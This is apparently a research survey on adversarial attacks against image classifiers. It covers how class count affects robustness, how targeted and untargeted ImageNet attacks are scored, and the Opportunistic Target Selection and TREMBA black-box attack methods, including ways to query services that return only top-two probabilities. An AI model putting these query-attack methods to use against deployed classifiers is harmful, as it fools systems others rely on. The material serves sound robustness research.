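In the 2018 paper, the remark on the number of classes contrasts the theorem with an earlier bound that seemed to show the opposite. The earlier bound is in the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues. It deals with an attacker who may only combine m randomly chosen directions, out of the d directions in image space. For a classifier whose scores are linear functions of the pixels, the smallest perturbation available to this attacker is about √(d/m) times the smallest one overall. The guarantee that it lies within a stated range of this value holds with a probability of more than

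1 − 2(K + 1)α,

where α is a small number that also determines the width of the range. For α = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is 94% with 2 classes and 78% with 10. With 1,000 classes the formula gives a negative number, so the guarantee is empty.

The formula is a lower limit on a probability. When it falls for large K, the proof guarantees less, but the attack doesn't necessarily fail more often. A smaller α restores the guarantee and slightly widens the range. With 250 random directions and a probability of 90%, the range for 10 classes is 0.86 to 1.19 times √(d/m) times the smallest perturbation overall, and for 1,000 classes it is 0.82 to 1.28 times the same quantity. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. The 2016 bound compares two perturbation sizes for the same classifier, and both shrink if extra classes bring the nearest boundary closer.

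A different kind of guarantee gets weaker in a way that does fit the expected trend. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, assume that each image combines a few patterns from a fixed dictionary, and that a linear classifier works on the list of patterns. They prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 size of at most ε can change the label if

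ε < c · M / (2D).

M is the smallest margin over all images, D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, and c is a number that depends on the dictionary and on how few patterns each image uses. Adding classes without changing the existing weight vectors can never decrease D or increase M. For example, if M drops from 3 to 2 and D rises from 1 to 1.5, the guaranteed safe perturbation falls by 56%.

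A smaller guarantee does not prove that attacks get easier, because perturbations above the limit might still fail and retraining could move the weight vectors closer together. Romano and colleagues add that researchers have observed the effect in practice, but for this they cite the 2018 paper with the theorem, which mentions "empirical results" without citing any. Neither paper includes a controlled experiment on the number of classes.

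### Experiments that change the number of classes

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) ran the first of the three experiments, in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with the ten digits as classes. For each dataset, they trained one network on the first few classes, another on those plus the next ones, and so on up to all ten. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the other two.

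They then ran several white-box attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value once by the full ε, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps. They tested only images that the network had labelled correctly and measured the percentage that kept the correct label under attack, which is 100% minus the fooling rate. Robustness fell on all three datasets as the number of classes grew. The trend was uneven, and the team acknowledges "some stochastic effects". The paper plots the trend as curves but doesn't give the average loss per added class.

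Each added class also adds training images, so the design does not separate the effects of the two. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the training set grows from 10,000 images for two classes to 50,000 for ten. In another experiment in the same paper, Sun and colleagues kept all ten classes and varied only the amount of training data. Robustness first fell as the data grew and recovered only later, with the latest recovery on CIFAR-10. Some of the robustness loss they attribute to extra classes could therefore come from extra data.

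Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, controlled for this when they tested their "Hypothesis E", that classifiers trained for fewer categories tend to be more robust. They trained two series of nine classifiers on MNIST. In each series, the first classifier was trained on the digits 0 and 1, the next on 0, 1 and 2, and the last on all ten. The training set grew with each digit in the first series. In the second, it always contained 10,000 images, divided equally between the digits. They chose MNIST because a network can reach about the same accuracy on ten digits as on two, so a difference under attack would not simply reflect a harder task.

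Robustness to FGSM fell as the number of digits increased in both series. In the first, the training set grew while the number of images per digit stayed roughly constant. In the second, the training set didn't grow, but the number of images per digit dropped from 5,000 to 1,000. The number of classes is the simpler explanation, because the amount of data could explain both declines only through two different effects, one from a larger training set and one from fewer images per digit.

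Two features of the experiment still call for caution. First, FGSM is a weak attack. Li and colleagues chose it because a strong attack might have fooled all the classifiers so often that no difference remained. Second, they added the digits in numerical order. The digits 0 and 1 look very different, while 8 and 9, which were added last, resemble several earlier digits. A network trained on 4 and 9 might be less robust than one trained on 0 and 1, though both have two classes. The decline could therefore partly reflect which digits the team added rather than how many.

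To account for class order, Qian and colleagues repeated their experiment with 20 random orderings of the CIFAR-10 classes. They kept all the images and changed only the labels. For each ordering they trained nine networks, or 180 in total. The first learned all ten classes, the second learned the first eight and grouped the last two as "other", and so on, down to a network that only distinguished the first class from everything else. All were ResNet-18 networks, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

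An ordinary untargeted attack has more ways to succeed on the ten-class network than on the two-class network, so the minimum over classes alone could produce a difference between them. To exclude this, the team counted only crossings of the boundary between the first class and the rest. If the first class was "dog", turning a dog into a cat or a cat into a dog counted as a success, but turning a cat into a lorry didn't, even though the ten-class network had made a mistake.

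Networks with more classes were still less robust. Reducing the number of classes from 10 to 6 changed little, but reducing it to 4 or 2 clearly improved robustness. With ordinary training and unaltered images, however, finer labels made the networks slightly more accurate on the same two-way task. The extra information in the labels seems to have improved accuracy but reduced robustness.

The effect in this experiment must come from training, because the count excludes the additional ways to fail. Extra classes can therefore help an attacker both by adding boundaries and by bringing an existing boundary closer to the images. The theorem's median bound also changes most when there are few classes, falling by 0.20 from 2 to 4 classes and by only 0.05 from 6 to 10. This similarity doesn't confirm the theorem, which covers crossings between any two classes.

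The same team then tried to recover the lost robustness without removing any labels. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, each to recognise one class, and predicted the class whose network gave the highest score. For a small convolutional network, the share of images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 rose from 47.5% to 55.5%. For ResNet-18 it rose only from 61.7% to 63.6%. Both versions choose between ten labels, so the number of labels doesn't fully determine how robust a classifier is.

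Ten networks also have many more weights than one, but size alone is an unlikely explanation, since a single ResNet-50 withstood no more attacks than a single ResNet-18. A more serious concern is that attacking ten networks at once is harder to do well. Qian and colleagues tried several methods and reported the strongest, but a better method might remove a gain of two percentage points. In one of their comparisons, which used a ResNet-50 and a different attack, the single network already did slightly better.

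All three experiments stop at ten classes, and in the most careful one, going from 6 to 10 classes made little difference. They support the claim that classifiers with very few classes are harder to attack, but extending the trend to 200 or 1,000 classes is an extrapolation. A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that vary the number of classes, whether by changing the label list of a zero-shot classifier or otherwise.

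### From nearby errors to queries

Both the theorem and the experiments concern whether adversarial perturbations exist within some distance of an image. The theorem proves that nearby points with a different label exist, but it gives no method for finding them and no upper bound on the number of queries needed. The experiments used white-box attacks, whereas a black-box attacker has to use queries to find the direction of the nearest errors.

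Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 result on random directions can be applied to a linear classifier and a 299 × 299 colour image, for which d is 268,203. An attacker who moves along one random direction typically has to go about √268,203, or roughly 518, times the distance to the nearest boundary. An attacker who uses the best combination of 2,682 random directions, 1% of the total, has to go only ten times that distance. The result assumes that the attacker already has this combination, but finding it takes queries.

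Extra classes could lower the query count by bringing the boundary closer, so that a rough estimate of the gradient is enough. They could also raise it for an attack that keeps switching between wrong classes, even though a better attack would need no more queries than before. None of the three experiments measures which effect is larger.

A zero-shot classifier would allow a direct test. An experimenter could attack the same images on the same network, with the same ε, using lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 labels, each containing the previous one. The test should include only images that the classifier labels correctly with the longest list. The smallest untargeted perturbation cannot grow as labels are added. Plotting fooling rate against queries for each list would show how much a given black-box attack benefits from the added labels.

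## Which wrong labels untargeted attacks produce on ImageNet

ImageNet has 130 classes for dogs and their close relatives, so a dog photograph has many wrong labels that are close to the correct one. An untargeted attack that changes the label of a foxhound photograph to "Irish wolfhound" counts as a success, just as it would if the new label were "fire truck". Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, considered such errors uninteresting and gave the example of one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. They did not raise this objection for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are all clearly different from each other.

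### Attacking towards the least likely class

Their remedy was a targeted attack with a fixed rule for choosing the target. If p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives class k for the unaltered image x, the target is

y_LL = argmin_k p(k | x),

the class that the classifier considers least likely. In a well-trained classifier this class usually has little in common with the correct one, so a successful attack might turn a dog into an aeroplane.

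The attack then raises the probability of that class in small steps:

x_{n+1} = clip_ε { x_n + α · sign(∇ log p(y_LL | x_n)) }.

Here α is the step size, and clip_ε keeps the image within the limit. In this white-box attack, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0–255 scale and took 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16. Their untargeted version takes the same steps but lowers the probability of the correct class.

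They tested both on Inception-V3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even at small values of ε, the least-likely-class attack made the classifier mislabel most images. This fooling rate doesn't measure how often the new label was the least likely class.

### Where transferred errors land

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues examined which wrong labels attacks produce. They used seven classifiers, from the older AlexNet to two vision transformers, and kept only the 19,025 validation images that all seven labelled correctly. They attacked each image on one model, aiming for a chosen target class, and then tested the altered image on the other models. They define a transfer as untargeted when another model's label is neither the correct class nor the target.

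The two attacks were PGD, with 50 steps and ε = 38/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm. Together they produced 289,244 adversarial images that transferred, 173,549 of them from PGD.

In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was already among the victim model's top five for the unaltered photograph, and in 59.6% it was second or third. If all 999 wrong labels were equally likely, the four in the top five would account for only 0.4% of errors.

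They also compared the wrong label with the correct one in WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges English words by meaning in a tree, which groups the classes into nested collections, such as "bird" within "vertebrate". The table gives the share of errors in which the wrong label was in the same collection as the correct one. The chance column gives the share expected if all wrong labels were equally likely, calculated from the number of classes.

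| Collection | Classes | Errors within the collection | By chance | Errors within the model's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 79.3% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Building | 14 | 19.3% | 1.3% | 76.5% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

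Errors are more likely to stay within a large collection, but size doesn't explain the figures for birds or cats. Mechanisms are unusual because almost none of their errors stayed in the collection, yet nearly two thirds went to a class in the model's top five. WordNet groups things by meaning, so two mechanisms may look nothing alike. A model's second choice can also be another object in the photograph. The top-five share therefore measures how often the wrong class was one the model already ranked highly, not how harmless the mistakes are.

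Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many untargeted successes are "plausible misclassifications". The perturbations still caused these errors, because every model had labelled every original image correctly. The team set the perturbation limit at nearly five times the common 8/255 to get enough transferred images, and the shares could differ at a lower limit. The study didn't include attacks that query the victim model. A similar pattern seems likely for those that lower the margin loss, because they start by pushing up the highest-scoring wrong class.

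The counts give mixed evidence on whether closely related classes make an image easier to attack. Canine photographs yielded about 21 transferred adversarial images each, compared with about 14 for the other photographs. This is consistent with the idea that having many similar classes brings a decision boundary closer to the image. Beverages don't fit the pattern, because they have only four classes but yielded about 31 adversarial images per photograph.

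### One image under coarser labels

Suppose an untargeted attack makes a classifier give a photograph of an English foxhound one of four wrong labels. WordNet places the foxhound among the canines, which belong to the mammals, then the vertebrates, then the organisms. An evaluator can merge all the classes in one of these groups into a single label and check whether the same attack still counts as a success.

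| Label after the attack | All 1,000 labels | Canines merged (871 labels) | Mammals merged (783) | Vertebrates merged (664) | Organisms merged (591) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish wolfhound | success | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| Tabby cat | success | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Goldfinch | success | success | success | failure | failure |
| Fire truck | success | success | success | success | success |

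Every column uses the same perturbed image and differs only in the scoring. In the 2021 data, merging the canine classes alone would remove 45,089 of the 289,244 successes, about 16%. Much coarser labels would remove most of them, because images of organisms and artefacts account for 93% of the successes, and only about 10% of those received a label outside their original branch.

Nobody designed the perturbations behind these figures to move an image out of its collection. An attacker who needed the model to label a dog as something other than a dog would search for a different perturbation and would succeed more often than the remaining 8,205 canine cases suggest. By the merging argument in the previous section, that attack can't be easier than the one on the full label list, but the recount doesn't show how much harder it is.

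### Which goal a test should use

By 2018 some researchers had stopped using untargeted attacks on ImageNet. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested published defences with untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they gave each of 1,000 images a random target class. They considered targeted success the more meaningful measure, especially on ImageNet, and it is also strictly harder to achieve.

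Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied the same standard to a defence of their own. Logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training whenever the network's raw scores for an image differ from its scores for the attacked version. With x′ as the attacked version of x, the extra term is

λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

averaged over a batch of training images, where λ sets its weight. Citing the problem of similar dog breeds, the team used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, both to train the network and to test it. The targets were random classes or the least likely class. With ε = 16/255 and at most ten steps, they reported that the defended network kept the correct label on 27.9% of images, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty.

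Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) replied in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so withstanding only those is a weaker claim for a defence than withstanding untargeted attacks. The difference could be large. If an attacker could, within ε, change a classifier's label for a foxhound to any of five similar breeds but to nothing else, an untargeted attack would always succeed. A random target would be within reach only 0.5% of the time and the least likely class never, so the defence would look almost perfect if judged by how often attacks reached their target.

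Kannan and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting every image that lost its correct label, whatever the new label was. An attack aimed at "fire truck" counted against the defence even if it ended at "Irish wolfhound". But an attack aimed at a specific label doesn't search for the nearest breed and may miss it.

Engstrom and colleagues then attacked the network that the defence's developers had released, using PGD with up to 1,000 steps at the same ε. Under targeted attack, the network still gave the correct label to 0.6% of images and gave the attacker's randomly chosen target label to 98.6%. Under untargeted attack, it gave the correct label to 0.1%.

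The change of goal lowered the defence's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The length of the attack mattered far more. The team had found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own test code already lowered accuracy considerably. Their plots show that the defended network's loss was bumpy around many images, so the attack succeeded but needed more steps.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may also come from different networks. The defence's developers told the team privately that the published results came from unreleased models. The developers' paper describes an Inception-V3, whereas *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the code that accompanies the reply, attacks a ResNet-50 on 64 × 64 pixel images. Later that year, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach et al., 2018) found that adversarial logit pairing can give some real robustness,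 and may add to that of adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed.

The argument against targeted tests doesn't depend on this case, because a test with one random target can miss the easiest wrong class on any image. As Athalye and colleagues note, a defender has to show that no attack method works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

The objection to untargeted tests is also valid, but it is about how harmful the errors are. A fooling rate of 90% might consist almost entirely of one dog breed being mistaken for another. This matters more for black-box attacks than for white-box ones. The 98.6% result shows that an attacker with exact gradients could choose even an unrelated label. Ozbulak and colleagues note that transferred perturbations reach a chosen class far less often than they cause some error, so an attacker who relies on transfer may have to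 accept whichever wrong label the attack produces.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of attacks and defences, addresses the dispute by running both untargeted and targeted tests. It covers eight ImageNet models, including one with adversarial logit pairing, and draws one random target class for each of 1,000 images. For an image of a dog, the random target is something other than a canine 87% of the time.

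Another solution is to keep the untargeted goal and merge the near-synonyms first. If G is the set of classes that count as acceptable answers for the image, the attacker lowers

m_G(x) = max_{k∈G} f_k(x) − max_{k∉G} f_k(x)

until it falls below zero. This is the margin loss with a group in place of the correct class. It lets the attacker choose the easiest serious error, as a test of a defence should, and gives no credit for a change of breed. Someone has to choose G, however, and the right choice depends on the use. Two speed-limit signs are close relatives in any hierarchy, but a car that confuses them may cause an accident.

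### Weighting errors by severity

Two proposals from 2025 grade errors on a scale instead of dividing them at a single cutoff. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) point out that the least likely class can depend on the background or on other objects in a photograph, so the least-likely-class rule picks targets that vary between images and between models. They choose targets by comparing class names instead. A language model turns each name into a vector, and the cosine similarity between two vectors measures how similar the classes are. This gives every class a fixed nearest and farthest target.

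Researchers ran five attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, measuring the similarity between labels separately with WordNet and with three language or image-text models. Depending on the similarity measure, attacks reached the most similar target 46% to 56% of the time on average, and the least similar 39% to 44% of the time. The fooling rate hardly changed, at about 80% for similar targets and 77% to 80% for dissimilar ones. Results varied widely between attacks and classifiers, so the average gap between similar and dissimilar targets is only a rough guide.

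Filus and Cruz-Duarte grade the resulting errors with an existing score, the Dissimilarity Metric. For each image, it ranks all the wrong classes by their distance from the correct one, as measured in the victim model's weights, and scales the rank of the predicted class to between 0 and 1. A correct label scores 0, the nearest wrong class on ImageNet about 0.001, and the farthest 1. An attack that fools the model on every image but always produces the nearest wrong class would average about 0.001, while one that fools it on only a tenth of the images but always produces the farthest class would average 0.1. Because the ranking depends on the victim model's weights, the same error can score differently on two models.

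In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) build the severity of a mistake into the perturbation limit. They measure how far a perturbation moves an image towards training images of other classes. In the weighted version, they divide this movement by the WordNet distance between the two classes. The limit therefore allows less movement towards a similar class than towards a distant one, and a model is penalised less for confusing foxhounds with wolfhounds.

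On six adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, the weighting changed the share of images that withstood attack by at most one percentage point. The most robust classifier scored 32% without it and 31% with it. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that the models fail to separate even distant classes. Their test supports this only weakly, because they shrank ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations to fit the weighted limit instead of searching for the worst perturbation it allows. The weighted limit permits only a subset of the perturbations that the unweighted one does, so a complete search could never find lower robustness under it, yet the measured robustness was lower on three of the six classifiers.

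## Opportunistic Target Selection: queries lost between wrong classes

A large number of classes can also make an untargeted attack use more queries. Tariolle and Yger showed this in May 2026 for attacks that only try to make the correct class less likely. Such an attack can move towards one wrong class and then another without settling on any, which they call class drift. Their remedy, Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS), lets the attack run for a short time and then commits it to the leading wrong class.

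### How class drift arises

SimBA keeps a change to the image if it lowers P(y), the probability of the correct class. Square Attack normally uses a margin loss, but if the attacker replaces it with cross-entropy loss, the attack keeps changes that lower log P(y). The two rules accept the same changes, because log P(y) falls exactly when P(y) does. Neither rule depends on which wrong class gains probability.

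Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.80 for foxhound, the correct class, 0.08 for wolfhound, and 0.12 for the other 998 classes together. If an attack moves probability only from foxhound to wolfhound, the label changes once foxhound drops below 0.44. If the attack instead spreads that probability evenly over all 999 wrong classes, the label is still "foxhound" when foxhound has dropped to 0.30, with wolfhound still at about 0.08.

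Class drift is impossible with two classes, because any probability one class loses goes to the other, and the label changes at 0.5. With K classes, the correct class can, in the worst case, remain the most probable until its probability falls to 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for 1,000.

Real attacks fall between the even spread and the full transfer. The formula for the softmax probability gives

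log P(y) = f_y − log Σ_k exp(f_k),

where f_k is the raw score of class k. Raising the score of a wrong class k by a small amount lowers log P(y) by P(k) times that amount. The loss therefore rewards gains by each wrong class in proportion to the probability it already has. In the example, 40% of this reward is for raising wolfhound's score and 60% is for raising the scores of the other 998 classes, few of which have any chance of overtaking foxhound.

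### Committing to the leading wrong class

OTS can be added to an existing score-based attack without changing how the attack alters the image. In its simplest version it has four steps:

1. Run the attack in its ordinary untargeted form for T iterations.
2. Find the wrong class with the highest probability, t = argmax_{k≠y} P(k | x′), where x′ is the image as altered so far.
3. From then on, judge each change by whether it raises P(t).
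4. Stop when the classifier gives any wrong label or the iteration limit is reached.

Any wrong label still counts as a success, so the attack remains untargeted even though it now aims at one class. It keeps the same target until the end, even if another class scores higher than the target.

In their main experiments, Tariolle and Yger used a slightly more complicated rule. The attack committed to a class once that class had led the other wrong classes for 10 consecutive accepted changes with SimBA, or 8 with Square Attack. SimBA chose its target after a median of 12.5 iterations and Square Attack after 141. They later found no significant difference between fixed values of T from 5 to 500, and now recommend the fixed switch.

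### Results on five classifiers

The main experiment covered five ImageNet classifiers: four convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Tariolle and Yger attacked the same 100 photographs on each, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They used SimBA, Square Attack with cross-entropy loss, and Bandits, which estimates gradients. They allowed up to 10,000 iterations for the first two attacks and 5,000 for Bandits.

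Each attack ran in three versions: untargeted, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target. The oracle target is the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached on the same image, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. Five classifiers, three attacks, three versions and 100 images make 4,500 runs. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

| Classifier | SimBA | SimBA + OTS | Square Attack | Square Attack + OTS | Bandits | Bandits + OTS |
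|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 46 |
| ResNet-18 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 35 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 41 |
| ResNet-50 | 43 | 70 | 81 | 94 | 25 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46 | 52 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 24 |

On ResNet-50, OTS raised SimBA's fooling rate from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. The oracle versions, which were given the eventual class in advance, did almost no better, at 70% and 95%.

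Most of the benefit comes from this ResNet-50, which accounts for 27 of the 40 extra successes that SimBA had with OTS and all 13 that Square Attack had. This network may have been unusually hard to attack. Tariolle and Yger needed a median of 366 queries to fool it using Square Attack with margin loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues had needed a median of 213 on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of only 4/255, and failed on 0.3% of images. Tariolle and Yger's higher limit should have made the attack faster, so the two teams probably attacked networks with different weights.

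OTS saved fewer iterations than one might expect from the fooling rates. Over all five classifiers, OTS lowered the failure-adjusted mean by 29.5% for Square Attack, from 1,076 to 759 iterations, but by only 4.8% for SimBA, from 5,426 to 5,164. If OTS lets SimBA fool an image at iteration 9,000 that it would otherwise never fool, this adds a full success to the fooling rate but saves only 1,000 iterations.

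For SimBA and Square Attack, the untargeted attack reached the class OTS had chosen in only 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the classifier. In the rest, drift led to a different class. OTS still nearly matched the oracle, so on many images the attack must have been able to reach more than one wrong class.

Tariolle and Yger also compared the directions of SimBA's perturbations on ResNet-50. After 500 iterations, the untargeted perturbation was at an angle of about 80° to the one aimed at the oracle class, while the OTS perturbation was at about 30°. The smaller angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs share a random seed, and whenever OTS picks the oracle class, the two attacks apply the same rule to nearly the same sequence of proposed changes. Their perturbations would end up close together even if the direction were poor.

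Bandits gained nothing from opportunistic target selection. The attack, introduced in *Prior Convictions* (2018), improves its gradient estimates by reusing information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. Tariolle and Yger argue that this already gives the attack a direction. That may be true, but even an accurate estimate of the gradient of log P(y) still rewards all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. Bandits also fooled each classifier on fewer than half of the images, and aiming at the oracle class didn't help either, so something other than drift may have limited it.

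### Why margin loss makes the remedy redundant

Margin loss reselects the highest-scoring wrong class at every query, while OTS selects it once. The table shows how strongly each objective rewards a small rise in each score in the foxhound example. A negative number means the objective rewards a fall.

| Objective | Foxhound (correct) | Wolfhound (leading wrong class) | Other 998 classes together |
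|---|---|---|---|
| Lower log P(foxhound) | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Raise log P(wolfhound) | −0.80 | +0.92 | −0.12 |
| Lower the margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Once OTS has chosen wolfhound, the attack follows the second row, which is close to the margin loss in the third row. The two become less similar if another wrong class overtakes wolfhound, because OTS keeps wolfhound as its target while margin loss switches to the new leading class.

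Tariolle and Yger tested the connection by running Square Attack on ResNet-50 with both losses and a limit of 15,000 iterations. The counts are in iterations, and each Square Attack iteration uses one query.

| Version of Square Attack | Fooling rate | Median over successes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 335 | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy + OTS | 98.0% | 756 | 1,791 |
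| Cross-entropy, oracle target | 99.0% | 640 | 1,865 |
| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% | 366 | 1,453 |
| Margin + OTS | 98.7% | 396 | 1,583 |

With cross-entropy loss, OTS made nearly all the failed attacks succeed. With margin loss, it left the fooling rate unchanged and made the attack slightly slower, though the slowdown was not statistically significant. The results for the two losses may cover different sets of images, since a rate of 98.7% is impossible with 100 images but fits 74 successes out of 75, and the significance test for margin loss covers 74 images. A difference of 0.7 percentage points between the losses therefore means little, but the gap between 85% and 98% is far too large to be explained by a difference in images.

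For an attacker using Square Attack, the simplest remedy is to keep its default loss. Tariolle and Yger object that margin loss needs the raw scores at every iteration, which some services don't return. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, an early score-based attack, had already shown a way round this. They computed the margin from probabilities alone, as

log P(y) − max_{k≠y} log P(k).

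The term log Σ exp(f_k) is the same for every class and cancels in the subtraction, so the result equals the difference between the raw scores. An attacker can calculate this difference even when a service returns only its top two classes, because until the attack succeeds those are the correct class and the leading wrong one. OTS needs the probability of its chosen class, which could fall outside the top two.

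SimBA could also use margin loss, but Tariolle and Yger didn't test that combination, so it is unclear how much of the 27-point gain it would match. Some new attacks still use the simpler objective. *STROKE* (2026), published in October, draws strokes on the image and, in its untargeted form, keeps those that lower the correct class's probability. It is not known whether class drift slows it down, since placing strokes is a different kind of search from SimBA's.

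Margin loss has the opposite effect in targeted attacks. For a target class t, the loss is max_{k≠t} f_k − f_t, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it made Square Attack waste queries. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than t keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out. They saw this particularly on ImageNet, which has many classes, and switched to cross-entropy loss on the target class.

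The difference follows from the two goals. An untargeted attack has to raise any one wrong class above the correct one, and a change in which wrong class scores highest can only help it. A targeted attack has to bring all 999 other classes below its target, and each time it lowers the highest of them, another may become the highest.

### A median that rises as the attack improves

In the 15,000-iteration test with cross-entropy loss, OTS succeeded on 13 more of the 100 images, but the median number of iterations rose from 335 to 756. Tariolle and Yger attribute the rise to the 13 additional images, which are hard and take many iterations.

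With 85 successes, the median is the query count for the 43rd fastest image, and with 98 it is halfway between the counts for the 49th and 50th. The median would therefore have moved to slower images even if OTS had made no difference to the original 85.

This probably explains only part of the rise. Margin loss fooled about the same share of images with a median of 366 queries, so including the hard images doesn't by itself raise the median to 756. Committing permanently to the class that leads early may be slower on ordinary images than following whichever class is closest at the time. The oracle version, which also has a fixed target, had a median of 640.

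The medians favor plain cross-entropy over OTS, but a mean that includes failures favors OTS. If the published means cover only successes, as the medians do, counting each failure as 15,000 iterations gives a mean of about 4,460 for the untargeted attack with plain cross-entropy, 2,060 with OTS and 1,630 with margin loss. An attacker who needs to fool as many images as possible should therefore prefer OTS to plain cross-entropy.

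### A near class matters more than many classes

Tariolle and Yger then tested whether committing to any target would be enough. When they gave each attack a random wrong class as its target on ResNet-50, the fooling rate fell from 43% without a target to 14% for SimBA, and from 81% to 53% for Square Attack with cross-entropy loss.

Aiming at a random class can be worse than drifting because it works against the easiest error. In the foxhound example, an attack that tries to raise the probability of "teapot" is penalized for any rise in the wolfhound score, while a drifting attack is partly rewarded for it.

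The opposite test targeted the wrong class that the classifier ranked highest on the unaltered image, which requires no exploration. It succeeded on 79% of images with SimBA, compared with 80% for full OTS, and on 96% with Square Attack, the same as full OTS. These OTS figures are higher than the 70% and 94% in the main experiment, so the test conditions must have differed, and only the comparison between this method and full OTS within each attack is reliable.

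SimBA's early changes to the image are so small that the original runner-up was still the leading wrong class every time OTS chose a target. Square Attack changes larger patches, which alters the class ranking more. With Square Attack, OTS chose the original runner-up in 64% of runs, and five iterations of exploration raised the fooling rate from 96% to 99%.

These tests help explain why untargeted attacks are easy. The classifier had 1,000 classes in every test, and only the direction of the attack changed. Having 999 possible wrong labels was of little use to an attacker targeting a random one, while targeting a single well-chosen class worked almost as well as a full search. The ease of an attack depends on how close the nearest wrong class is, and having many classes helps by making a close one more likely.

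Transfer attacks follow the same pattern. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) found that they reach a target class more often when the classifier ranks it higher on the unaltered image. Ozbulak and colleagues likewise found that most transferred errors fall within the victim model's original top five classes.

### Where OTS makes no difference

OTS did not help against adversarially trained classifiers. Tariolle and Yger attacked two of them, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, using 50 images. SimBA had success rates of 22% to 28% and Square Attack 56% to 70%, with no significant difference between the untargeted, OTS and oracle versions.

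They attribute this to how difficulty is distributed across images. On the ordinary ResNet-50, many images take between 100 and 5,000 iterations, so a better direction could save some. On the adversarially trained one, only 9 or 10 images were in that range. For nearly all the others, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or was still failing at the limit. The untargeted attack failed on 22 images and each targeted version on 21. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a small benefit, but a gain of 27 points would have meant 13 or 14 more successes.

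On ordinary classifiers, difficulty predicts the savings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.19. The main experiment used a single random seed for each attack. In a separate check on ResNet-50, the benefit was significant with all five seeds for both SimBA and Square Attack, so a lucky seed doesn't explain the result on that model.

All the experiments used ImageNet. Tariolle and Yger expect OTS to help less on datasets with fewer classes, where the probability taken from the true class can spread to fewer wrong classes, and they suggest testing it on CIFAR-10. The two-class case supports them, since drift cannot occur with only one wrong class. But with more classes, the amount of drift depends on how many wrong classes are plausible for a given image. If an ImageNet photograph has only three or four, the remaining 995 or so may add very little drift.

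## TREMBA: searching with a trained perturbation generator

With Opportunistic Target Selection, the attacker picks which wrong class to aim for but still tries random changes to the image. TREMBA, which Huang and Zhang posted in 2019 and published at the ICLR conference in 2020, improves the changes themselves. Before the first query, the attacker trains a neural network, the generator, to produce perturbations that fool surrogate models. The attacker then uses queries to adjust the generator's output until it fools the victim model.

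### Training the generator

The generator consists of an encoder E, which turns the image x into a short list of numbers z called the code, and a decoder D, which turns the code into a perturbation the size of the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The encoder halves the width and height four times and outputs eight numbers for each point of the resulting 14 × 14 grid, so the code has 1,568 numbers.

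The perturbation is

δ = ε · tanh(D(z)).

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel value can change by more than ε, whatever the code is. The attacker can therefore alter the code freely without clipping the perturbation.

During training the surrogate model stays fixed, and the encoder and decoder learn to lower

max( F_y(x + δ) − max_{k≠y} F_k(x + δ), −κ ),

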